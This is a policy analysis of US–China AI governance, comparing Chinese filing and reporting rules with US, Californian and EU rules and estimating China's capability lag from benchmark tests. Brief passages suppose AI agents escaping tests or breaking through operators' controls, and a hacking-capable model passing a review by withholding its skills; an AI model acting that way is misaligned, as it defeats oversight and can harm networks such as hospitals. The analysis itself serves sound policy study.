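
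Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, during trade talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places it under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent said afterwards he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape human control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

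Trump and Xi endorsed the arrangement at their summit in Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House promises another exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promises one "in November 2026".

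Neither government specified which incidents would count or what information it would have to share, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

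Under either suggestion, the channel would not have warned Beijing about Mythos in April, because it would cover incidents, not the capabilities of a new model that has not yet broken into anything. Triolo also noted that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. China already has such rules for successful break-ins, but they don't cover alarming test results that harm no network.

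The dialogue may be more useful than the channel. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese testers could learn from American methods how to measure a model's hacking skills, but they would still need a model to test. Bessent did not promise to share results for American models.

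### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement.

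The next round of the dialogue was due separately. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November but were still working out the agenda and participants. There appears to be no public report from early December that the meeting took place. The governments may have held it quietly or postponed it. They could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but that would be a generous reading because officials had set a later date for the dialogue.

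Relations had worsened in the meantime. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. This could plausibly have caused a delay, but nobody has publicly said there was one.

### Other ways to learn about American models

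The Chinese government has several ways to learn about American models without the developers' consent or help. The table shows what each could reveal about a model like Mythos.

| Route | What officials could learn | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers and system cards | The developer's own account of its tests and safeguards | Officials can't check the results |
| Use of a public version such as Fable 5 | How the model performs on ordinary tasks | Safeguards hide its hacking skills |
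| Unauthorised use of Mythos | How the model performs on chosen tests | Anthropic can detect and cut off the user |
| Government dialogue | Testing methods and, perhaps, news of incidents | Each government decides what to share |
| Unofficial dialogue | What American experts worry about | Participants have no duty to answer |
| Distillation | Skills that a Chinese model can copy from American answers | It copies poorly what the American model refuses to do |

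A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release. It can describe the model's dangerous capabilities in more detail than any known part of a Chinese filing. But it is only a written disclosure, and the developer can leave out anything that would help an attacker. Chinese officials can read it as soon as any American officials who also have to wait for publication.

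Officials can run their own tests through ordinary use. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies makes this harder, but officials could use accounts registered abroad. A chatbot that answers difficult programming questions well probably has some of the knowledge needed for hacking, so a skilled tester could learn something about Mythos even from Fable 5. The tester still couldn't determine how often the unrestricted model would succeed in a real attack.

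Unofficial meetings are common. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to discuss how to grade AI risks and what "loss of control" means, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In August 2026, Chinese government agencies attended a "Track 1.5" dialogue in Beijing, meaning one that includes both officials and private experts, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). These meetings help officials understand published results and learn which risks worry American experts. They probably reveal much less about unreleased models, because company employees have strong reasons to keep those secret.

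### The distillation allegations

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to another, usually more capable, model and trains its own model on the answers so that it responds in a similar way. The developer never sees the other model's weights.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, had apparently distilled its Claude models. It counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. OpenAI has accused people connected with Moonshot of similar conduct. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November Reuters report in The Business Times, covers both accusations.

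Moonshot has rejected suggestions that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. In July, two months before Anthropic published its figure, it told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot could be right about the main source of K3's performance even if it also collected answers from Claude. The Reuters report includes no denial from Alibaba or Z.AI.

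Anthropic's figure is hard to check because only the company can see its records. Anthropic also campaigns for tighter American restrictions on China, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese companies depend on its models. But people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Z.AI, which would make little sense if neither company had been distilling. One of them said that Moonshot had started using answers from Google's and Meta's models instead. Together, these accounts make it likely that some Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale, but they don't show how much those developers gained.

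The scale alone does not point to state involvement. An account that sent one question every ten seconds, day and night, would send 8,640 a day. To reach 200 million, a company would need

200,000,000 / 8,640 ≈ 23,000 account-days

or about 230 accounts running for 100 days. Real campaigns probably look different, but a private company could afford one of this size.

Neither the reported allegations nor the accounts of Reuters' sources include any claim that the Chinese state directed the distillation or received the results. In August the commerce ministry promised "all necessary measures" after Bessent floated sanctions on developers that steal intellectual property. The government was defending its companies, which it might do whether or not it was involved in the distillation.

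The state could still benefit. A company that has collected millions of Claude's answers will know a lot about where Claude is strong, and officials could ask for that knowledge or demand the data under the Data Security Law. They could also test a distilled Chinese model and infer that the American one is probably at least as good at the copied skills. These methods would work badly for learning about Mythos. Nothing public shows that the exchanges included Mythos, and if developers asked Fable 5 about hacking, they would mostly have collected refusals.

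### Defensive access and the case for refusal

China's case for access is that it needs Mythos to defend its own systems. If Mythos finds flaws that human experts miss, the companies allowed to use it can fix their software before others can. Repairs to widely used foreign products would eventually protect Chinese users too, but nobody with access has much reason to search software that only Chinese organisations run. A hospital in Chengdu that runs such software could remain exposed to flaws that an American agency with access to the model could find quickly.

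The July break-in at Hugging Face gives this argument some support, because restrictions meant to stop attackers hindered the company's defense. According to The Standard, Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 only after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

The American case for refusal is that a user who asks Mythos to find a flaw can repair it or exploit it, and Anthropic couldn't easily tell from the request which the user intended. Chinese law makes this problem worse, because a Chinese provider that used Mythos to find a flaw in its own product would have to report it to the MIIT within two days, and the MSS can probably see some of those reports. American officials could therefore reasonably worry about giving access even to an honest Chinese company.

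They also worry about giving away a lead. Semafor notes that China could try to copy Mythos through distillation with access to it. Amodei has warned that advanced Chinese AI could threaten American military superiority or deepen repression within China, and he called the Communist Party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. In November Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

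Beijing appears to accept much of this reasoning for its own models. In August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed that access to future models depend on their power and risks. Two months later the government proposed rules banning the export of AI that can attack critical infrastructure. If a Chinese company built an equivalent of Mythos, those rules would probably stop it from giving the model to an American hospital.

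The case for refusing to hand over Mythos is therefore strong, but it doesn't rule out every kind of help. Anthropic or one of its partners could search for flaws in widely used Chinese software and report them to the companies that make it, which could then repair their products without using the model. The MIIT would still hear about each flaw within two days, so Anthropic or its partner would have to judge whether faster repairs were worth the risk that Chinese intelligence would use the flaws before everyone had installed the fix.

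## How the Chinese mechanisms compare

Beijing could not make Anthropic answer questions about Mythos. It has plenty of power over Chinese developers, but most of their duties begin late in a model's life cycle, and officials would learn what the model can do from only a few of them. The table compares six ways officials can learn about Chinese models.

| | Algorithm registry | Generative AI filing | Flaw reports | Security agencies' demands | Export registration | State-linked tests |
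| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Launch of a service that can influence public opinion | Launch of a public generative AI service of that kind | A flaw in the company's own product | A request from the agency | Export of a listed technology | An institute's choice or a developer's consent |
| Timing | Up to ten working days after launch | Before launch, in practice | Within two days | Any time | Before the export | Apparently after release, in the known cases |
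| Information | Description, data sources, self-assessment | Self-assessment, test questions, keywords, test account | Product, version, details of the flaw | Data or technical help | Recipient, technology code, end use | Test results |
| Depth of insight | Written disclosure | Written disclosure and query access | Written disclosure | Up to weight access | Written disclosure | Query access; weight access for open models |
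| Recipient | CAC | Provincial offices, then the CAC | MIIT, probably also the MSS | The agency that asks | MOFCOM | The institute, then perhaps a ministry |
| Unreleased models | No | Only shortly before launch | Only indirectly | Yes, if the agency knows of them | Only if the company exports the technology | Only with the developer's consent or an agency's help |
| Penalty | Up to 100,000 yuan for false materials; loss of filing | Delayed or blocked launch | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan in serious cases | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for refusing a data request | Unclear for failing to register | None |
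| Evidence about practice | Good | Fair, but mostly from 2024 | Fair on who sees reports, weak on their use | None public for model weights | Very little so far | Fair for a few published tests |

Article 48 of the Data Security Law sets the penalty for refusing a data request. These fines would not worry a leading developer, since 500,000 yuan is roughly $70,000. A three-month delay in launching a chatbot could cost it far more, so the CAC has the strongest routine leverage over companies, even though its rules contain no large fines for AI developers.

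### Late triggers and shallow access

None of the six mechanisms begins when a company trains a model, so a company could finish a model months before it has to submit any document about it. This is partly because the drafters of the generative AI rules were mainly worried about what the public would read. Their April 2023 draft would have applied the government's information controls to all training data. The final version applied them only to output the general public could see, according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The change was a relief to developers, who would have struggled to train competitive models without the wider internet. It also gave officials less reason to examine a model before it became a product.

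MOFCOM's draft counts the computing power used in training, but a company has to calculate it only when it wants to export something.

Deeper forms of access seem to reach fewer models. The algorithm registry has thousands of entries, and officials could probably query most of the 1,245 generative AI services that the CAC has accepted. CAICT's published test covered only fifteen models, and there is no public record of a developer giving unreleased weights to a security agency. These figures count different things, so they are only roughly comparable, but the differences are large.

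The evidence is also best for the mechanisms through which the state learns least. Anyone can read the registry's public entries, but they contain almost nothing about capability. The state could learn the most through MSS requests to developers for help, but how often the MSS makes them is not visible to anyone outside the system.

Different agencies may hold different facts about the same model. MOFCOM might learn from an export form that the model has more than two trillion parameters. The CAC might know how it answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and the MIIT might know that the model's app had a serious flaw in March. An official with all three files wouldn't know how well the model could hack, but would probably have a good idea of which company to visit to find out.

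It is unclear whether any one official has the flaw reports, the chatbot tests and the registrations. The MIIT has to pass on flaw reports, but no comparable published rule appears to make the CAC share its chatbot tests with the MSS, or MOFCOM share its registrations with the CAC. The agencies may share them anyway.

### A strong hacking model that stays in-house

Suppose that in March 2027 the hypothetical Hangzhou developer finishes training a model that is as good as Mythos at breaking into computers. It gives the model to 200 of its own engineers and has no plans to sell it. Assume the rules are the same as in early December 2026.

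The company doesn't have to tell anyone when it finishes training the model. The algorithm registry and the Interim Measures apply to services for the public, and the model isn't a public service. The company doesn't have to notify MOFCOM because nothing has left the country. The AI Industry Alliance's voluntary safety commitments wouldn't oblige the company to tell the state either.

In April the engineers use the model to search the company's existing chatbot app for flaws, and it finds forty. The company has to report them to the MIIT within two days. This is probably the first compulsory report the model would cause, but the only clue that the model exists would be the jump from, say, two flaws a month to forty. If the engineers searched only other companies' software, even this clue could be missing.

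In May the company wants its Singapore office to have the model. If the model meets one of the thresholds in MOFCOM's draft, the company has to register the export before copying the weights to a server there. A company that entered the technology code for AI capable of attacking critical infrastructure on the form would be telling the ministry almost exactly what it needed to know. But the company could avoid registering by keeping the weights in Hangzhou and letting the Singapore engineers use the model online.

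An accident might alert the state faster. If the model escaped from a test in June and damaged a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report the incident within hours. The hospital might not know what had attacked it, so it might not mention AI. If the model escaped but did no damage, the company would probably not have to report anything.

The security agencies could demand the weights at any time from March, but they would first need to suspect that the model existed. An institute such as CAICT could test the model if the company invited it.

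So the state's best chance of an early warning is informal. One of the 200 engineers might mention the model to the company's Party organisation. The founder might tell a vice-minister about it while asking for help getting chips. An investor or the owner of a rented data centre might notice an unusually large training run. A secret that 200 people know would be hard to keep for a year, and some founders would be eager to boast. But officials in Beijing might hear only a rumour that a company in Hangzhou had something impressive, and they would have to test the model properly before they knew whether to worry.

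### American, Californian and European rules

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told the New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face "quite different" legal requirements for testing before deployment. The main difference he described, according to The Star, is that California requires companies to plan for AI that escapes human control or causes a large number of deaths, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection.

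Singer made this comparison early in 2026. Since then, the US government has created its own review, and China has proposed export rules that mention hacking. His contrast still fits the rules for product launches, but it concerns what the rules cover, not how strict they are. California requires developers to write plans and publish information, but no state official tests a model or approves its release.

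The next table adds the federal and European rules.

| | What the authority gets before release | Does it bind developers? | Content or capability? | Models for internal use only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's generative AI filing | Dossier and test account | Yes, though the test account rests on practice | Content | Outside the rules |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No | Cyber capability | A developer may ask for an assessment |
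| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework; a report by the time of release | Yes | Catastrophic risks, which the developer assesses | Regular summaries of risk assessments |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has reached the compute threshold; documents on request | Yes | Systemic risks, which the developer assesses | Mostly outside, if use is purely internal |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on qualifies. If it does, the developer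 can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

The order's timing is useful to a government because officials could begin testing a model like Mythos up to a month before the selected companies that get it first. The order doesn't specify whether access means queries or weights. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerously good at biology could fall outside it.

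All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal analysis, suggests participation may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. It also notes that the government had earlier considered a 90-day review.

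Outsiders can't yet check how the American review works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the test metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. To outsiders, the American system is about as opaque as the Chinese one, although China publishes its test standard while the NSA's benchmark is classified.

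California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering the Hangzhou model. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

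If the Hangzhou developer were a large Californian company, an official could therefore read about its model by about June, even without a launch, export or accident. The company would write the summary itself, and if it had never assessed the model's hacking skills, it would have no assessment of them to summarise. But its published framework would have to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, so saying nothing at all would be hard to defend.

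Chinese developers have no comparable duty to publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises the SemiAnalysis study, reports that the researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases. Since 3.6% is about 31 releases, companies apparently disclosed something for the remaining 13, but not a result that matched a specific model.

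The EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty that begins with training. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will. The law presumes systemic risk when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and a developer planning a large training run could know before the run ends that its model will pass that level. However, the Act targets models for the European market, and its preamble largely excludes models that serve purely internal processes, so it probably would not cover the Hangzhou model.

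The Act requires developers of models within its scope to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. Developers carry out the tests themselves. Those that sign the voluntary Code of Practice also promise to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time a model goes on the market. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general-purpose provisions have applied since August 2025 and that the system depends on institutions having enough capacity to run it.

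On paper, the Commission can inspect models more closely than the CAC can. When it investigates, Article 92 lets it request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Interim Measures don't mention source code. The Commission can also impose far larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

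The federal government may still make some of its voluntary measures binding. Prabhakar and colleagues found no comprehensive federal AI statute as of August. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also override state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with the same 10^26 threshold as California, covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its original text would have barred new state obligations in those areas, but one of its sponsors said in November that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Their survival matters here because the federal order has no equivalent of California's internal-use summaries. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers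 the timing and scope of any new law uncertain under divided government.

For now, the US federal government relies on promises and advice. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies that signed a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The milestones it lists don't include giving the auditor's findings to the government.

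In October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they cover cases in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks through its operator's controls, as well as near misses. The practices could cover an escape that did no damage, which China's incident rules do not. They would not cover a successful hack that testers told a model to carry out, however capable it showed the model to be.

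### A strict gate with the wrong tests

China controls the release of ordinary AI products more intrusively than the United States or the EU. A company with its own model may spend months adjusting a chatbot's answers until officials are satisfied, and the process, as far as it is known, has no clear end point. Before its stock market listing, Z.AI warned investors in a filing quoted by The Star that it couldn't be sure regulators would always find it compliant, which "may expose us to significant legal, financial and operational consequences". Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the federal order rules out such a requirement under its own authority.

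The difference is smaller for the few most capable models. No known action by the CAC against a leading Chinese model has been as drastic as the US government's June order on Mythos and Fable 5. But the US government used export powers in a single case, while a Chinese developer can expect to go through the filing process each time it launches a public service based on its own new model.

The Chinese gate, though, tests the wrong things for preventing strategic surprise. Officials may have query access for longer than the 30 days in the American order, but a model with Mythos's skills could still pass by refusing to use them. The NSA is supposed to measure those skills directly. Outsiders can't judge how well it does so, but measuring them is at least the right way to assess cyber risk.

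Officials built the Chinese filing to control what the public reads, and it seems to do that fairly well, so it would be unfair to call it a failure on these grounds. Officials also have reasons not to add much to it. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told the New York Times that China doesn't want strict rules, especially binding laws, to weaken companies' incentives to innovate. A serious hacking test for every new chatbot would be a large burden, and most would be nowhere near dangerous.

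A compute threshold would let officials focus on the strongest models. MOFCOM has already proposed one, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the ministry said it had referred to international practice. But 10^26 FLOP would be a poor choice for a domestic safety rule, since no Chinese model released by October 2026 is thought to have reached it. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered the largest ones. If Beijing wanted to learn about the Hangzhou model before hearing a rumour, a duty to report on internal use like California's, combined with a threshold close to the EU's, would help more than a stricter version of the present filing.

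## What this means for US estimates of Chinese AI progress

American officials can't read a Chinese developer's filings or demand its test results, so they mostly judge China's progress by testing models after their release. This works fairly well for assessing the released models, but it could underestimate what Chinese developers have if they finish models long before releasing them or keep the strongest versions for themselves.

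The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI matters for US policy. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* recounts an argument by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. Testers usually express the lead as a capability lag, the time between one country reaching a level of AI capability and the other reaching it.

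### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests both American and foreign models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in similar terms in November 2025.

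CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
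| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All fields | Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The hacking benchmark has 285 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberate flaw to reach hidden text. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's result from a subset of the tasks. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

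To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by

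10^(460 / 400) ≈ 14

If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI's last step was to convert the gap from points into months. It plotted each country's best models by release date and checked when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a statistical error of plus or minus 28 points. If the American frontier gained roughly 460 points in those eight months, or about 58 a month, that error equals only about two weeks of progress.

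The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them contain tasks that are not public, so a developer can't train on them even by accident. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 badly on both of these benchmarks and on hacking. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but every model scored at least 90% there, which left little room to show a difference.

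### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's next long report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller gap. Z.AI released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so there it was about four months behind. Z.AI had placed the model's coding ability between those of two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but had published no hacking results.

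The report also shows how easily a tester can underestimate a model. On the mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower until CAISI adopted a prompt that Z.AI had used. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have attributed the lower scores to the model's ability.

The UK's AI Security Institute reached similar conclusions about hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The institute also tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier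 even when it came out.

UK AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025. It treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models.

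| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Not listed here |
| Flaws in which the model gained full control (out of 41) | Not listed here | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" (out of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The model being tested has to turn each flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. K3 never achieved the most serious kind, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine.

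K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest publicly available American models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for noisy behaviour, so a real company would be harder to attack.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, because American models tend to refuse requests for attacks and so provide few examples to copy. But distillation doesn't always leave a model especially weak at hacking. GLM-5.2, whose developer also faces distillation allegations, was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

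The joint test was preliminary, and K3's combined hacking score is based only on ExploitBench. UK AISI promised to test the model more fully once its weights were public, but the posts it had listed by 26 October include no follow-up.

### Epoch's estimate and the rival rankings

Qian writes that Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch recently put Z.AI's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

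| Source of the estimate | Chinese model | What it measures | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mostly general capability | About 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
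| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | General capability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch's estimate of six to seven months and CAISI's of eight are for different Chinese models, released about four months apart, so they don't necessarily conflict. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2, which was released closer to GLM-5.3 and comes from the same developer, is about the same as Epoch's. Epoch also uses a different mix of benchmarks and, in this case, compares two models, while CAISI estimates when the American frontier was at the Chinese model's level.

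The last difference can matter a lot after a sudden advance. Suppose the best American model normally gains 10 points a month and scored 100 in February. In April an unusually good model adds an extra 40, so the American score in June is

100 + (4 × 10) + 40 = 180

A Chinese model that scores 100 in June is four months behind if the tester asks when an American model first scored 100. It is eight months behind if the tester divides the 80-point gap by the normal monthly gain. Both figures are correct, but the first shows how old the Chinese model's abilities are, while the second is a better guide to how much progress China still has to make.

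UK AISI estimates that open models lag by four to seven months. It warns that this estimate can't be used to predict how quickly they will match the jumps in hacking ability it saw in April 2026, including the one from Mythos.

Some rankings show a much narrower gap. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the top Chinese model trailed the top American one by 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from about 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The gap was much wider on another index, Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 later scored 65 on that index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47, a gap of 28%.

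A percentage gap in scores is hard to interpret. When several good models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together, as they did in CAISI's mathematics tests, so a gap of 3% could represent weeks or many months of progress. CAISI's and Epoch's estimates of the lag in months are more useful for comparing countries. Together they suggest that public Chinese models were about six to eight months behind between April and September 2026. Tom's Hardware says the lag could grow to nine months.

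### What the Chinese registry adds

China's algorithm registry can help CAISI decide which developers are worth testing, because its public entries show who is building what and roughly when officials accepted it.

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries, about 1.5 per organisation, so the filings come from many small developers as well as the familiar large ones. An analyst who counted every entry as a new Chinese model would greatly overestimate the number of models, because one product can have several algorithms and many products use someone else's model.

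Counting registry entries is an even worse way to measure capability, because it would make Tencent look 16 times as important as DeepSeek. An American analyst could have found DeepSeek in the registry well before R1, but nothing in the public entry would have made it stand out.

The dates on the CAC's lists may be more useful than the counts. If a developer regularly published a model's weights months before its chatbot using that model was listed, official review was probably not delaying the weights. If the listing regularly came first, review might be holding models back. The CAC publishes its lists in batches every month or two, and an entry doesn't always identify the model version, so the dates would give only a rough idea of the delay.

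### Correcting for release delays

Public tests measure the gap between Chinese and American models by release date, but a developer has a model before it releases it. If Chinese developers wait longer than American ones to release their models, they will appear further behind than they are.

Let A be the date on which an American developer first has a model at some level of capability, and C the date on which a Chinese developer first has one. The public sees each model after a delay, so

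public lag = (C + Chinese delay) − (A + US delay)

The internal lag, C − A, is therefore

internal lag = public lag − (Chinese delay − US delay)

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 February. A Chinese company releases an equally good model on 1 October, after holding it for three months. The public lag is eight months, but the Chinese company finished its model on 1 July, so the internal lag is six. If the American company had instead held its model for five months before the February release, it would have finished on 1 September the previous year, and the internal lag would be ten months.

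| Public lag | Chinese delay | US delay | Internal lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 3 months | 1 month | 6 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 8 months | 10 months | 2 months | 0 months |

These delays are hypothetical. The America First Policy Institute estimated that the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead in early 2026, which gives a rough idea of the American delay. There seems to be no comparable public estimate for Chinese developers.

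The formula must use the American delay for the older model in the comparison. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that is how long OpenAI held GPT-5 before releasing it in 2025. How long American companies hold their models now will affect comparisons with the Chinese models of 2027.

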